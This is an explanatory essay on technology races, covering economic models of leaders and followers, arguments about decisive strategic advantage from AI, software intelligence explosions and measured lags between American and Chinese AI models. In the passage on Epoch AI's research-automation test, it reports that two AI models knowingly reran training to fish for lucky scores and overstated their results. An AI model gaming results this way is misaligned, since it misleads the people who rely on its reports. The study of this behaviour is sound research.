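However, the test is indirect, because it compares whole industries and does not follow particular leaders to see who overtook them. Later studies have given mixed results. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen review them in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (2021) and judge that the upside-down U "has held up reasonably well". Their exceptions include a study of American data, which found that innovation fell as competition rose, at every level of competition, and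 a study of Spanish data, which found that innovation rose. The American study suggests that British firms may have been closer to one another technologically. Differences in the data could also explain the contrast.

### When distance makes catching up harder

In the step-by-step models, free copying is equally likely to succeed however far behind the follower is. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, Piazza and Zheng (2019) assume instead that a follower's costs rise as it falls behind. They argue that a firm with old technology has more of the leader's patents to get around, and that knowledge takes longer to spread across a wide gap. One of their examples is James Watt's 1769 patent on the separate condenser, a part that rivals needed for their own improved steam engines.

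In their model a leader competes with a group of followers, any of whom can overtake it with one success:

1. When the leader is one step ahead, followers can do research as cheaply as it can. Its lead is at risk.
2. If the leader advances again before a follower succeeds, it is two steps ahead. Catching up now costs so much that followers stop trying.
3. With nobody chasing it, the leader stops too.
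4. Occasionally something outside the firms' control, such as the loss of patent protection, cuts the gap back to one step, and the contest starts again.

The second step ahead brings in no extra income and is valuable only because it makes the lead safer. If one more advance cut the hazard rate from 0.5 to 0.05, a lead that earns 10 a year would be worth 100 instead of about 18. The leader would therefore be willing to spend a great deal on that advance.

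Under some assumptions, the model has more than one stable outcome. In one, only followers innovate, the lead keeps changing hands, and growth is high. In others, leaders innovate too, but growth is lower because their success leaves more and more industries in the state where no firm is trying to innovate. Piazza and Zheng (2020), in a revised version under the same title, find that higher monopoly profits or longer patents make the economy more likely to end up in a low-growth outcome with long-lasting leaders.

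Piazza and Zheng also looked at the research budgets of leading American firms in the ten most research-intensive industries between 1962 and 2018. Once a leader had more than half the market, or had led for at least ten years, its research effort fell as its advantage grew. The model predicts this for a leader whose rivals have given up. But the pattern would look much the same if old industries had fewer discoveries left to make, so it is fairly weak evidence for the motive in the model.

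A leader can make its own approach harder to follow without blocking other approaches. In Andrews's model, the cost of the standard research method also rises with the gap, but a follower can switch to an unconventional one. This "crazy" method is less likely to work, but its cost doesn't depend on how far behind the follower is. Andrews gives the example of superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. In the mid-1980s, most researchers expected organic compounds to work at the highest temperatures. Two scientists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, neither an expert in organic compounds, tried a class of metal oxides instead and broke the temperature record by a wide margin.

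Once a follower has switched to the unconventional method, the leader can't discourage it by pulling further ahead. Suppose that method succeeds for followers at a hazard rate of 0.1 a year. A lead that earns 10 a year is then worth at most 67, however large the lead is. Andrews finds that a cheaper unconventional method also reduces effort when the firms are close, because the follower has less to fear from dropping back and the leader gains less from a big lead.

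### Lasting leaders in endless contests

A contest without a finish line can produce a leader that stays ahead for a very long time. As with preemption in a milestone race, the follower may give up while there is still plenty to compete for. But the leader first has to build a large enough gap, and the contest can reopen if followers find a cheaper way to catch up.

How rivals behave depends mostly on the cost of catching up. If that cost rises steeply with distance, a leader has a strong reason to keep advancing until its rivals stop. If a firm that is behind can buy or invent the next technology as cheaply as the leader can, the lead tends to alternate. Rasmusen describes a model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum in which firms compete for one patent after another, and holding the current patent gives no advantage in the search for the next. The current holder does less research than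 its challengers because a new invention would replace income it already has. *The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2015) models two firms that compete on price and can invest to lower their costs as technology improves. The firms typically leapfrog each other, each holding the low-cost position for a time.

The effect of spillover depends on how close copying brings the follower to the leader. In the models of Aghion and colleagues, copying brings the follower level, and the two are then equally likely to make the next advance. Real firms may not be equally matched at that point. If the old leader still has better researchers or equipment and makes advances at twice the follower's rate, it will regain the lead two times out of three. If copying always stops just short of the leader's newest technology, the follower can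 stay close for years without getting in front. Easy copying then reduces what the leader earns from each advance, but the leader doesn't necessarily lose first place.

The models' predictions depend on details that would be hard to measure in a real industry. In *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008) had people play research races with no fixed end and a series of prizes. In theory, small changes in the rules should have decided whether the players kept competing or one became an entrenched leader, but the players responded to those changes much less than predicted. They invested most when the race was close, as in Rasmusen's model, and in most versions of the game the races still tended towards an entrenched leader and less research overall.

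## Does a lead grow or shrink as progress speeds up?

In most models of endless competition, technology advances at a fairly steady pace, so a gap of a given size takes about as long to close in one decade as in the next. If progress speeds up, the same capability lead can be closed in less time. Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 10 ideas a year. They need three years to reach the leader's present level. If they start finding 100 a year, they need less than four months, so the time lead shrinks by nine-tenths even though the capability lead is still 30 ideas.

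This happens because the rivals speed up straight away, perhaps by drawing on the same published research as the leader. If they had to reach the leader's present level before they could work at its present speed, they would retrace its path three years late. The leader would stay three years ahead, and its lead in ideas would grow as progress sped up.

### A hoard of secret ideas

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one AI project could pull far ahead even if progress is gradual. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, started from a remark by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". People who share this view often expect so many companies and countries to contribute that none could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo put the chance that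 a single project could do so at 30 percent or more, for these reasons:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a great power that got 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
2. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years would be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today, so an AI project might well start with one.
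4. The project could keep its lead for the few years that matter by hoarding what it discovers.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the objection that the project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project can publish its ideas or keep them secret. Suppose the leader finds 12 ideas a year and keeps them secret, while nine rivals each find 10 and publish them. Each rival gains 90 ideas a year, and the leader gains 102 because it can read those 90 as well as use its own 12. The capability lead therefore grows by 12 ideas a year, although the leader does less than an eighth of the research.

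The hoard is useful only while it stays secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because staff and spies would still work at human speed. He also thought a company could keep secrets much better than a whole economy could. A project that sells nothing also needs someone to pay for it. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind was then costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, and he expected investors or a government to support a secret project for perhaps five years.

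Both assumptions are open to doubt, especially the one about money. A project that sells its technology can spend the income on chips and staff, so one that refuses to sell may fall behind. However, a company can often sell a service without revealing how it works, as search engine companies do.

The rivals could also form a coalition. If the nine in the example shared their ideas only with one another, they would gain 90 a year and the leader only 12. Kokotajlo replied that AI research is harder to pool than trade because it depends on a few gifted people talking face to face, and that a successful coalition would be another project with a chance of a decisive advantage. That may be right, but hoarding ideas would no longer protect the original leader.

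### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo later found an error in the fourth step, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. In the first version, he had treated a hoard of ideas and a lead in time as the same thing. The table shows what happens to a hoard of 30 ideas as everyone speeds up, and the time lead that would be decisive under the second step.

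| Ideas that rivals find per year | Time lead from a hoard of 30 | Time lead that would be decisive | Hoard needed for a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 30 years | 300 |
| 100 | 3.6 months | 3 years | 300 |
| 1,000 | 11 days | 3.6 months | 300 |

The last column never changes because the argument assumes that the time lead needed for a decisive advantage shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. A hoard of 30 ideas is a tenth of what the leader needs both before and after everyone speeds up. To be three years ahead at the faster pace, the leader has to find another 270 ideas that nobody else has. Kokotajlo called this almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

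The problem would not arise if every project kept all its ideas secret. Kokotajlo compares that case to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. But if nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them still grows a little, but the leader loses most of its three-second lead.

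How much of its time lead the leader keeps depends on its share of the research. Suppose the stock of published ideas doubles every year, the follower has only those ideas to draw on, and the leader finds one secret idea for every nine that others publish. However many secret ideas the leader started with, it eventually has about 11 percent more ideas than the follower, a time lead of just under two months. If it finds three secret ideas for every seven published, it eventually has 43 percent more, a time lead of about six months.

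The second case is close to one that Kokotajlo still takes seriously, in which a single company does 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Kokotajlo thinks that share would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, and expects such an advantage to be more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change because leaks will not speed up as much as the technology. But in discussing the review, Kokotajlo accepted that the correction leads to nearly the opposite of the original conclusion. A time lead shrinks faster when progress is more widely shared.

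Christiano had meanwhile conceded part of the original claim. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes, Christiano agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. His doubts were about smaller entities such as companies. A major power may do a large share of the world's research, so hoarding would work better for it than for a company.

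### The same six months, a growing gap

If a follower retraces the leader's path exactly half a year later, the time lead never changes. The capability lead may still change, depending on how capability grows.

| How capability grows | Difference between leader and follower | Ratio of leader to follower |
|---|---|---|
| By a fixed amount each year | Stays the same | Falls towards 1 |
| By a fixed percentage each year (exponential) | Grows | Stays the same |
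| By a percentage that keeps rising (faster than exponential) | Grows | Grows |

If capability doubles every year, a leader with a six-month lead is always 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as capable as the follower, even though the absolute difference between them doubles every year.

Faster-than-exponential growth can occur when a technology helps to improve itself. A simple example is dA/dt = A², where A is capability. Doubling A doubles the percentage growth rate, so a technology that is twice as good gains capability four times as fast. The solution is A = 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date of the "blow-up", when the formula gives infinite capability. A follower half a year behind has A = 1/(T + 0.5 − t). Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio between them:

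1 + 0.5 / (T − t)

| Time left before the leader's blow-up | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 7 |
| 1 week | 27 |

The time lead is six months in every row. The rivals might hardly notice the difference at five years. They might also mistake the growth for ordinary exponential growth, since capability's annual growth rate would be 20 percent then and 25 percent one year later, a change that noisy measurements could easily hide.

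No real technology becomes infinitely good, so something must stop the growth before T. Suppose capability can't rise above the level the leader reaches one month before the blow-up. The leader stops there, seven times as capable as the follower, which keeps improving and catches up six months later. In all, the leader is at least twice as capable as the follower for about ten months.

This is how a continuous contest could come to resemble a milestone race. There is still no finish line, but a head start that kept the leader 10 percent ahead for years puts it ahead by a factor of seven within months. If the leader can use those months to stop the follower from ever catching up, which is far from certain, reaching the period of runaway growth first is like winning the prize V. Otherwise, the follower reaches that period half a year later and the contest continues.

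Capability also has no natural unit, so these ratios are harder to interpret than they look. Suppose a model's score on some test rises by 20 points each time its capability doubles, and capability doubles every year. A half-year lead is then always worth 10 points on the test, even though the difference in capability keeps growing. The time lead is six months on either scale.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

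Tom Davidson applied the same mathematics to whole economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, so if one country's output is eight times another's and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this, because an economy could invest its output in more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to invest. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

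A country's output is Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant that sets the pace. This is the solution to the earlier equation dA/dt = A², with a starting size and a constant added. A country that starts larger grows faster and reaches any given output sooner.

Suppose two economies don't trade or learn from each other, and one starts at 1.5 times the size of the other. If the larger would grow to infinite size in 20 years, the smaller would take 30. The larger would be twice the size of the smaller after 10 years, three times its size after 15, and 11 times its size after 19.

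Trade weakens this argument, since countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. America produces about 25 percent of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the rest of the world could trade as a bloc with 75 percent and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow the rest. America and its allies together already produce more than half. Davidson thinks America could get there on its own through its lead in AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would put America at about 70 percent. That figure works if the eightfold rise is measured relative to everyone else's output, so that America's goes from one-third of theirs to eight-thirds.

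No country makes everything it needs, either. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and rebuilding that capacity elsewhere would be slow and expensive. Davidson replies that if an abrupt end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that started with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half. This assumes equal losses, but a leader that relied heavily on imported machinery might lose more. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, with the leader accepting slightly slower growth for a while.

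Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. A leader has to discover each technology, but a follower can take apart the leader's chips or robots, or train its own AI on the outputs of the leader's AI. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, by itself made such systems much easier to reproduce.

The leader would also have good reasons to sell its AI abroad, because AI would be most productive when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. If several American AI companies competed for German customers, American AI would end up helping German workers build robots in German factories. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

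Such an effort would require a coalition to stay together. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. People who expect this may not want to join the first bloc. A single country faces less of this risk, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

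A company would find it easier than a country to control what it sells, but it would start from far behind. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company's holdings doubled every month, it would overtake everyone else in nine months. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. At that rate, overtaking everyone else would take more than eight years, and the company would probably have lost its monopoly on AI long before then. Davidson later judged the company more likely to succeed, reasoning that AI would have improved much further by the time it started building.

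Even a very large lead might not last once growth slows. If the leader reaches the limits of technology first, the others can catch up, as in the example with a maximum level of capability. Davidson suggests that a leader could keep an advantage by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest could stay richer after its technological lead had gone.

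### Whether copying speeds up too

Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about copying in the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the online forum LessWrong. Kokotajlo thought that people copy at human speed. Suppose engineers take six months to work out how a new product works and build their own. If the leader is advancing 100 times faster than today, it makes 50 years' worth of progress in that time, so the copy is obsolete by the time it is finished.

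Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention more than imitation, since imitators start with extra clues. If imitation also became 100 times faster, the six-month delay would fall to under two days.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo pictured a leader with superintelligent AI and rivals with only human engineers. Davidson assumed that a country such as Germany would also have good AI, bought from America or China. Both accepted that a follower with strong enough AI could copy quickly, so their disagreement was about how much worse the follower's AI would be.

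Here Davidson moved some way towards Kokotajlo's view. Using figures from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research accelerates very sharply, Davidson estimated that AI six months behind might be at as great a disadvantage as if it had a millionth of the computing power. The leader's advantage would be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. Davidson agreed that Germany might then copy too slowly if it had to use Chinese AI. But if two American projects were nearly level, competition could give German companies access to the best AI.

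Kokotajlo and Davidson still disagreed about what happens after software progress levels off and followers obtain AI that is nearly as good. If building the new factories takes many years, followers have time to recover. Kokotajlo expected the leader to control more than half of the useful economy by then. Davidson thought companies such as ASML might hold out for a large share of the profits, since they could wait six months and deal with the second-placed AI developer instead. Industrial growth matters most to this disagreement, but neither side has much evidence about it. Kokotajlo called *AI 2027*'s picture of it an "extremely unconfident best guess".

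### AI that improves AI

AI progress would feed on itself most directly if AI did the research. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, build on an argument by Eth and Davidson (2025) that fully automating AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion". Automated researchers would find better algorithms, which would allow more or better automated researchers to run on the same chips. Those would find further improvements, and so on, without anyone having to build a new chip factory.

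The model holds the supply of chips fixed, and one of its key numbers is r, the returns to software research. Each time total research to date doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. If r is 1, software improves exponentially. If r is above 1, each doubling in efficiency takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes more.

Suppose software efficiency is doubling every year when the loop starts, all further progress comes from the loop, and the follower stays six months behind. In every case, the leader's software is 1.4 to 1.5 times as efficient as the follower's at the start. The table shows how the two compare once the leader's software has become 100 times more efficient.

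| Returns to software research (r) | Time the leader takes to improve 100-fold | Leader's software efficiency as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21 years | 1.05 |
| 1 | 6.6 years | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 years | 3.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 years | 7.5 |

A fairly small change in r therefore determines whether a six-month lead becomes insignificant or very large. The equation dA/dt = A² corresponds to an extremely high r, where improvements never get harder to find, so it shows an extreme case of a growing lead.

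Davidson and Houlden also account for three factors that the table leaves out: how much AI speeds up research when it first takes over, how far software is from the best that is physically possible, and how much efficiency is lost when researchers work in parallel. A thousand copies of an AI researcher will make some of the same discoveries, so they won't achieve a thousand times as much as one.

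### Diminishing returns and scarce hardware

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that self-improvement would give anyone a durable lead. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that AI performance has improved by roughly a fixed amount each time developers multiply computing power by a given factor, which is much slower than exponential growth. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to set the ultimate limits. China may do better than America on some of these, especially electricity. They conclude that competitors will soon catch up once their own systems start improving themselves, unless self-improvement by itself produces exponential returns.

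Their main point fits the first row of the table, where diminishing returns shrink a lead. But exponential growth is the wrong dividing line, because with a fixed time lead it keeps the ratio between leader and follower constant. The ratio grows only if growth is faster than exponential, and even then the follower can catch up when the leader reaches a limit.

Hardware could slow the loop well before anyone reaches the limits of software, because AI research depends on experiments that need a lot of chips. Suppose a fifth of a project's research time goes on experiments that smarter AI can't shorten. A developer whose AI does everything else 10 times faster than people completes its research 3.6 times faster overall. A rival whose AI is 100 times faster than people completes it 4.8 times faster. The rival's tenfold advantage in AI speed therefore makes its research only about a third faster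 than the developer's.

The strength of this objection depends on whether AI can find ways to use fewer or smaller experiments. If it can, the fifth shrinks too. If progress turns out to depend mainly on large training runs, a developer with more chips could overtake one with better AI researchers.

### How much of the research can AI do?

As of 2026, AI does much of the work of AI research but can't yet run the whole process by itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one of the more advanced examples. Given a rather vague prompt, Sol carried out Luna's post-training, the later stage of training in which developers improve a model's behavior and performance. OpenAI's researchers use Sol at every stage of development. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all the GPT-5.6 models below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

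Anthropic said much the same about itself that June. According to The Decoder, it reported that its Claude models could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made less than 10% of the decisions about direction. It also said that no system could yet design its own successor without human help, but that one "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

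A better model helps researchers work faster. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by the AI evaluation group METR, people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

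A developer that keeps its best model for its own staff could thus turn a capability lead into faster research. But this was one task, with an easily measured result. If such tasks took up half of researchers' time and the rest of their work went no faster, research overall would go about 1.3 times as fast.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in October 2026 that inventing a new method is harder to automate. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their work with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

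Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human method's gain. Sol achieved 35 percent of it on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training. After the researchers corrected for this and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure was 15 percent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also overstated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation made a method look good. Their own records show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check all the research done by such an AI, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

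Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so knowing the idea was not enough to make it work.

One technique is a small sample, and some inventions may be much easier for AI to find than this one. But CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, got a similar result in July 2026. It asked human researchers to grade papers that AI agents had written on the researchers' own questions, and the researchers rejected them (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). Both results will probably be out of date soon, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

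These tests help show how soon AI might run the research loop without people. They don't measure r, so they can't show what would happen to a lead afterwards. If r is below 1, the first developer to automate all of its research could still slowly lose its advantage over a rival six months behind.

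## How long do leads in AI last now?

In the last section's examples, the leader had a head start of six months. By most measurements from 2026, the best American AI models are between two and seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The leading American developers are closer to one another than that, and first place changes every few months.

Most of these measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers and sells access to. Since early 2025 the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States.

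### From scores to months

Researchers usually work out a lag from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks:

1. Take the follower's score on a benchmark and the date its model came out.
2. List the leaders' models by date, with their scores on the same benchmark.
3. Find the first one that matched or beat the follower's score.
4. Count the time between the two dates.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives the scores of open and closed models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind, or about five months.

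GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out 13 days before Kimi K2.6 and scored 149.9. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. The two Chinese models' scores were less than two points apart, but their lags differ by three months. This is because the best closed score rises in steps, and models with similar scores can fall on opposite sides of a step.

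A difference of two points is also well within the margin of error. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, the model would be more than eight months behind, and at the top it would be ahead of every closed model then on sale. The uncertainty in the gap is probably smaller than this, since errors in the index are likely to push different models' scores in the same direction. Averages are steadier than single comparisons, and Edwards and Emberson found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026.

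This kind of lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, whereas the time lead in the earlier sections is how long the follower will take to catch up. The two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did, which nobody can check until the follower has caught up.

### Three months behind, or seven

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi trailed Fable 5.2 by 31 points and led Ergo by only 14, but each gap was equivalent to about three months.

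The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison, because a follower's lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

Lags are longer in some fields. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) gives that lag for GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch's findings page, *Open-weight models*, also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

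GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, best illustrates how much the test matters, because several groups measured it. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used another index from Artificial Analysis. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier models in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and its British counterpart, UK AISI, did the same for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

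| What the comparison used | Closed model at about the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own account of coding benchmarks | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (British tests) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (American tests) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General ability (American tests) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
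| Long attack on a simulated network (British tests) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The estimated lag is shortest in the developer's own account and longest on the longest task. UK AISI treats its result on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because the model lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

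### Kimi K3 and the most dangerous skills

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). K3 looked close to the frontier on benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. Of the 35 benchmarks counted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12.

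British and American government testers found a larger gap in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, mostly by completing the early stages. It never ran its own code on the target, which the best models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

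However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models managed six or seven, so they differed in reliability as well as ability. The assessment did not convert these results into a lead in months. Its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it uses only the Chrome test.

K3.1 Pro closed much of that gap. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June and K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, a lag of about five months. The lag may be a little longer, since Mythos 5 was only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. So Amodei's lower figure of six months was about right, and his upper figure of 12 was too high.

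### The gap between America and China since 2025

Lags from different periods can be compared reliably only if they are based on the same measure. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its main index as models improve, so scores from different dates aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 scored 60 in April 2026, while the newer Fable 5.1 scored only 53 in October. Raschka used a different index from the same company, designed to keep a common scale. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides the history into eras and judges each era's models by the benchmarks that mattered then.

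| Measure | 2025 | Mid-2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index, average lag | 3 months | 4 months | |
| Raschka's comparison, at release of the weights | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) | 95 days (Kimi K3) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| British hacking tests | 6 to 10 months | 4 to 7 months | "Broadly held" |

The 2025 figure in the first row comes from Emberson (2025), in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*.

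China's first big gain came at the start of 2025. By yaroslavvb's calculation, V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was almost ten months behind in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek released R1, one of the first models to copy OpenAI's method of training models to reason at length. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was smallest around then and wider afterwards.

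Epoch's averages also show the gap widening slightly into early 2026. *Kimi K3*, an article in the open-models newsletter Interconnects, estimated that K3 then cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier estimate of six to nine that was debated. When K3.1 Pro came out in October, the programmer Simon Willison noted that only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored higher on the main Artificial Analysis index. K3.1 Pro scored 55, while Fable 5.1 and the latest models from OpenAI and Google each scored 53.

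The gap has followed no steady trend. On general tests it has ranged from about two to five months, and it was near the low end in late 2026. In hacking it narrowed in the first half of 2026 and has changed little since.

These figures would understate China's position if its closed models were better than its open ones, but in April 2026, at least, they weren't. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview came out on the same day as the open Kimi K2.6 and scored slightly lower on Epoch's index.

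### Who is in first place?

The scores Edwards and Emberson published also show how often the lead passed from one American developer to another. The table lists each model that took first place from another developer, starting with GPT-5.

| Date | Model that took the lead | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
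| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |

First place changed hands four times in less than ten months, or about five times a year. In the last three cases the new leader was ahead by about a point or less, so some of these changes may be noise.

By late 2026, which model led depended on the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index with 166, against 164 for Fable 5.1. But on software engineering alone it trailed 164 to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In October, Opus 5.5 ranked first on the main Artificial Analysis index.

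On 26 November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, though they thought it was poor at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). A week later, Fable 5.2 was first in Raschka's comparison. It is hard to count how often the lead changed in these months because different tests ranked different models first.

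### Equal scores and unequal work

A benchmark stops separating models once they all score near the top. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the problem:

| Test (score in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing bugs in real software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
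| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on Chrome's code (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On the first two tests, GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 and within about four points of the best score. On the private programming test, it got about half the leaders' score. An earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking from November 2025, showed the same pattern when CAISI tested it. It was within a point of GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge but scored 40 percent on a set of hacking challenges where GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent.

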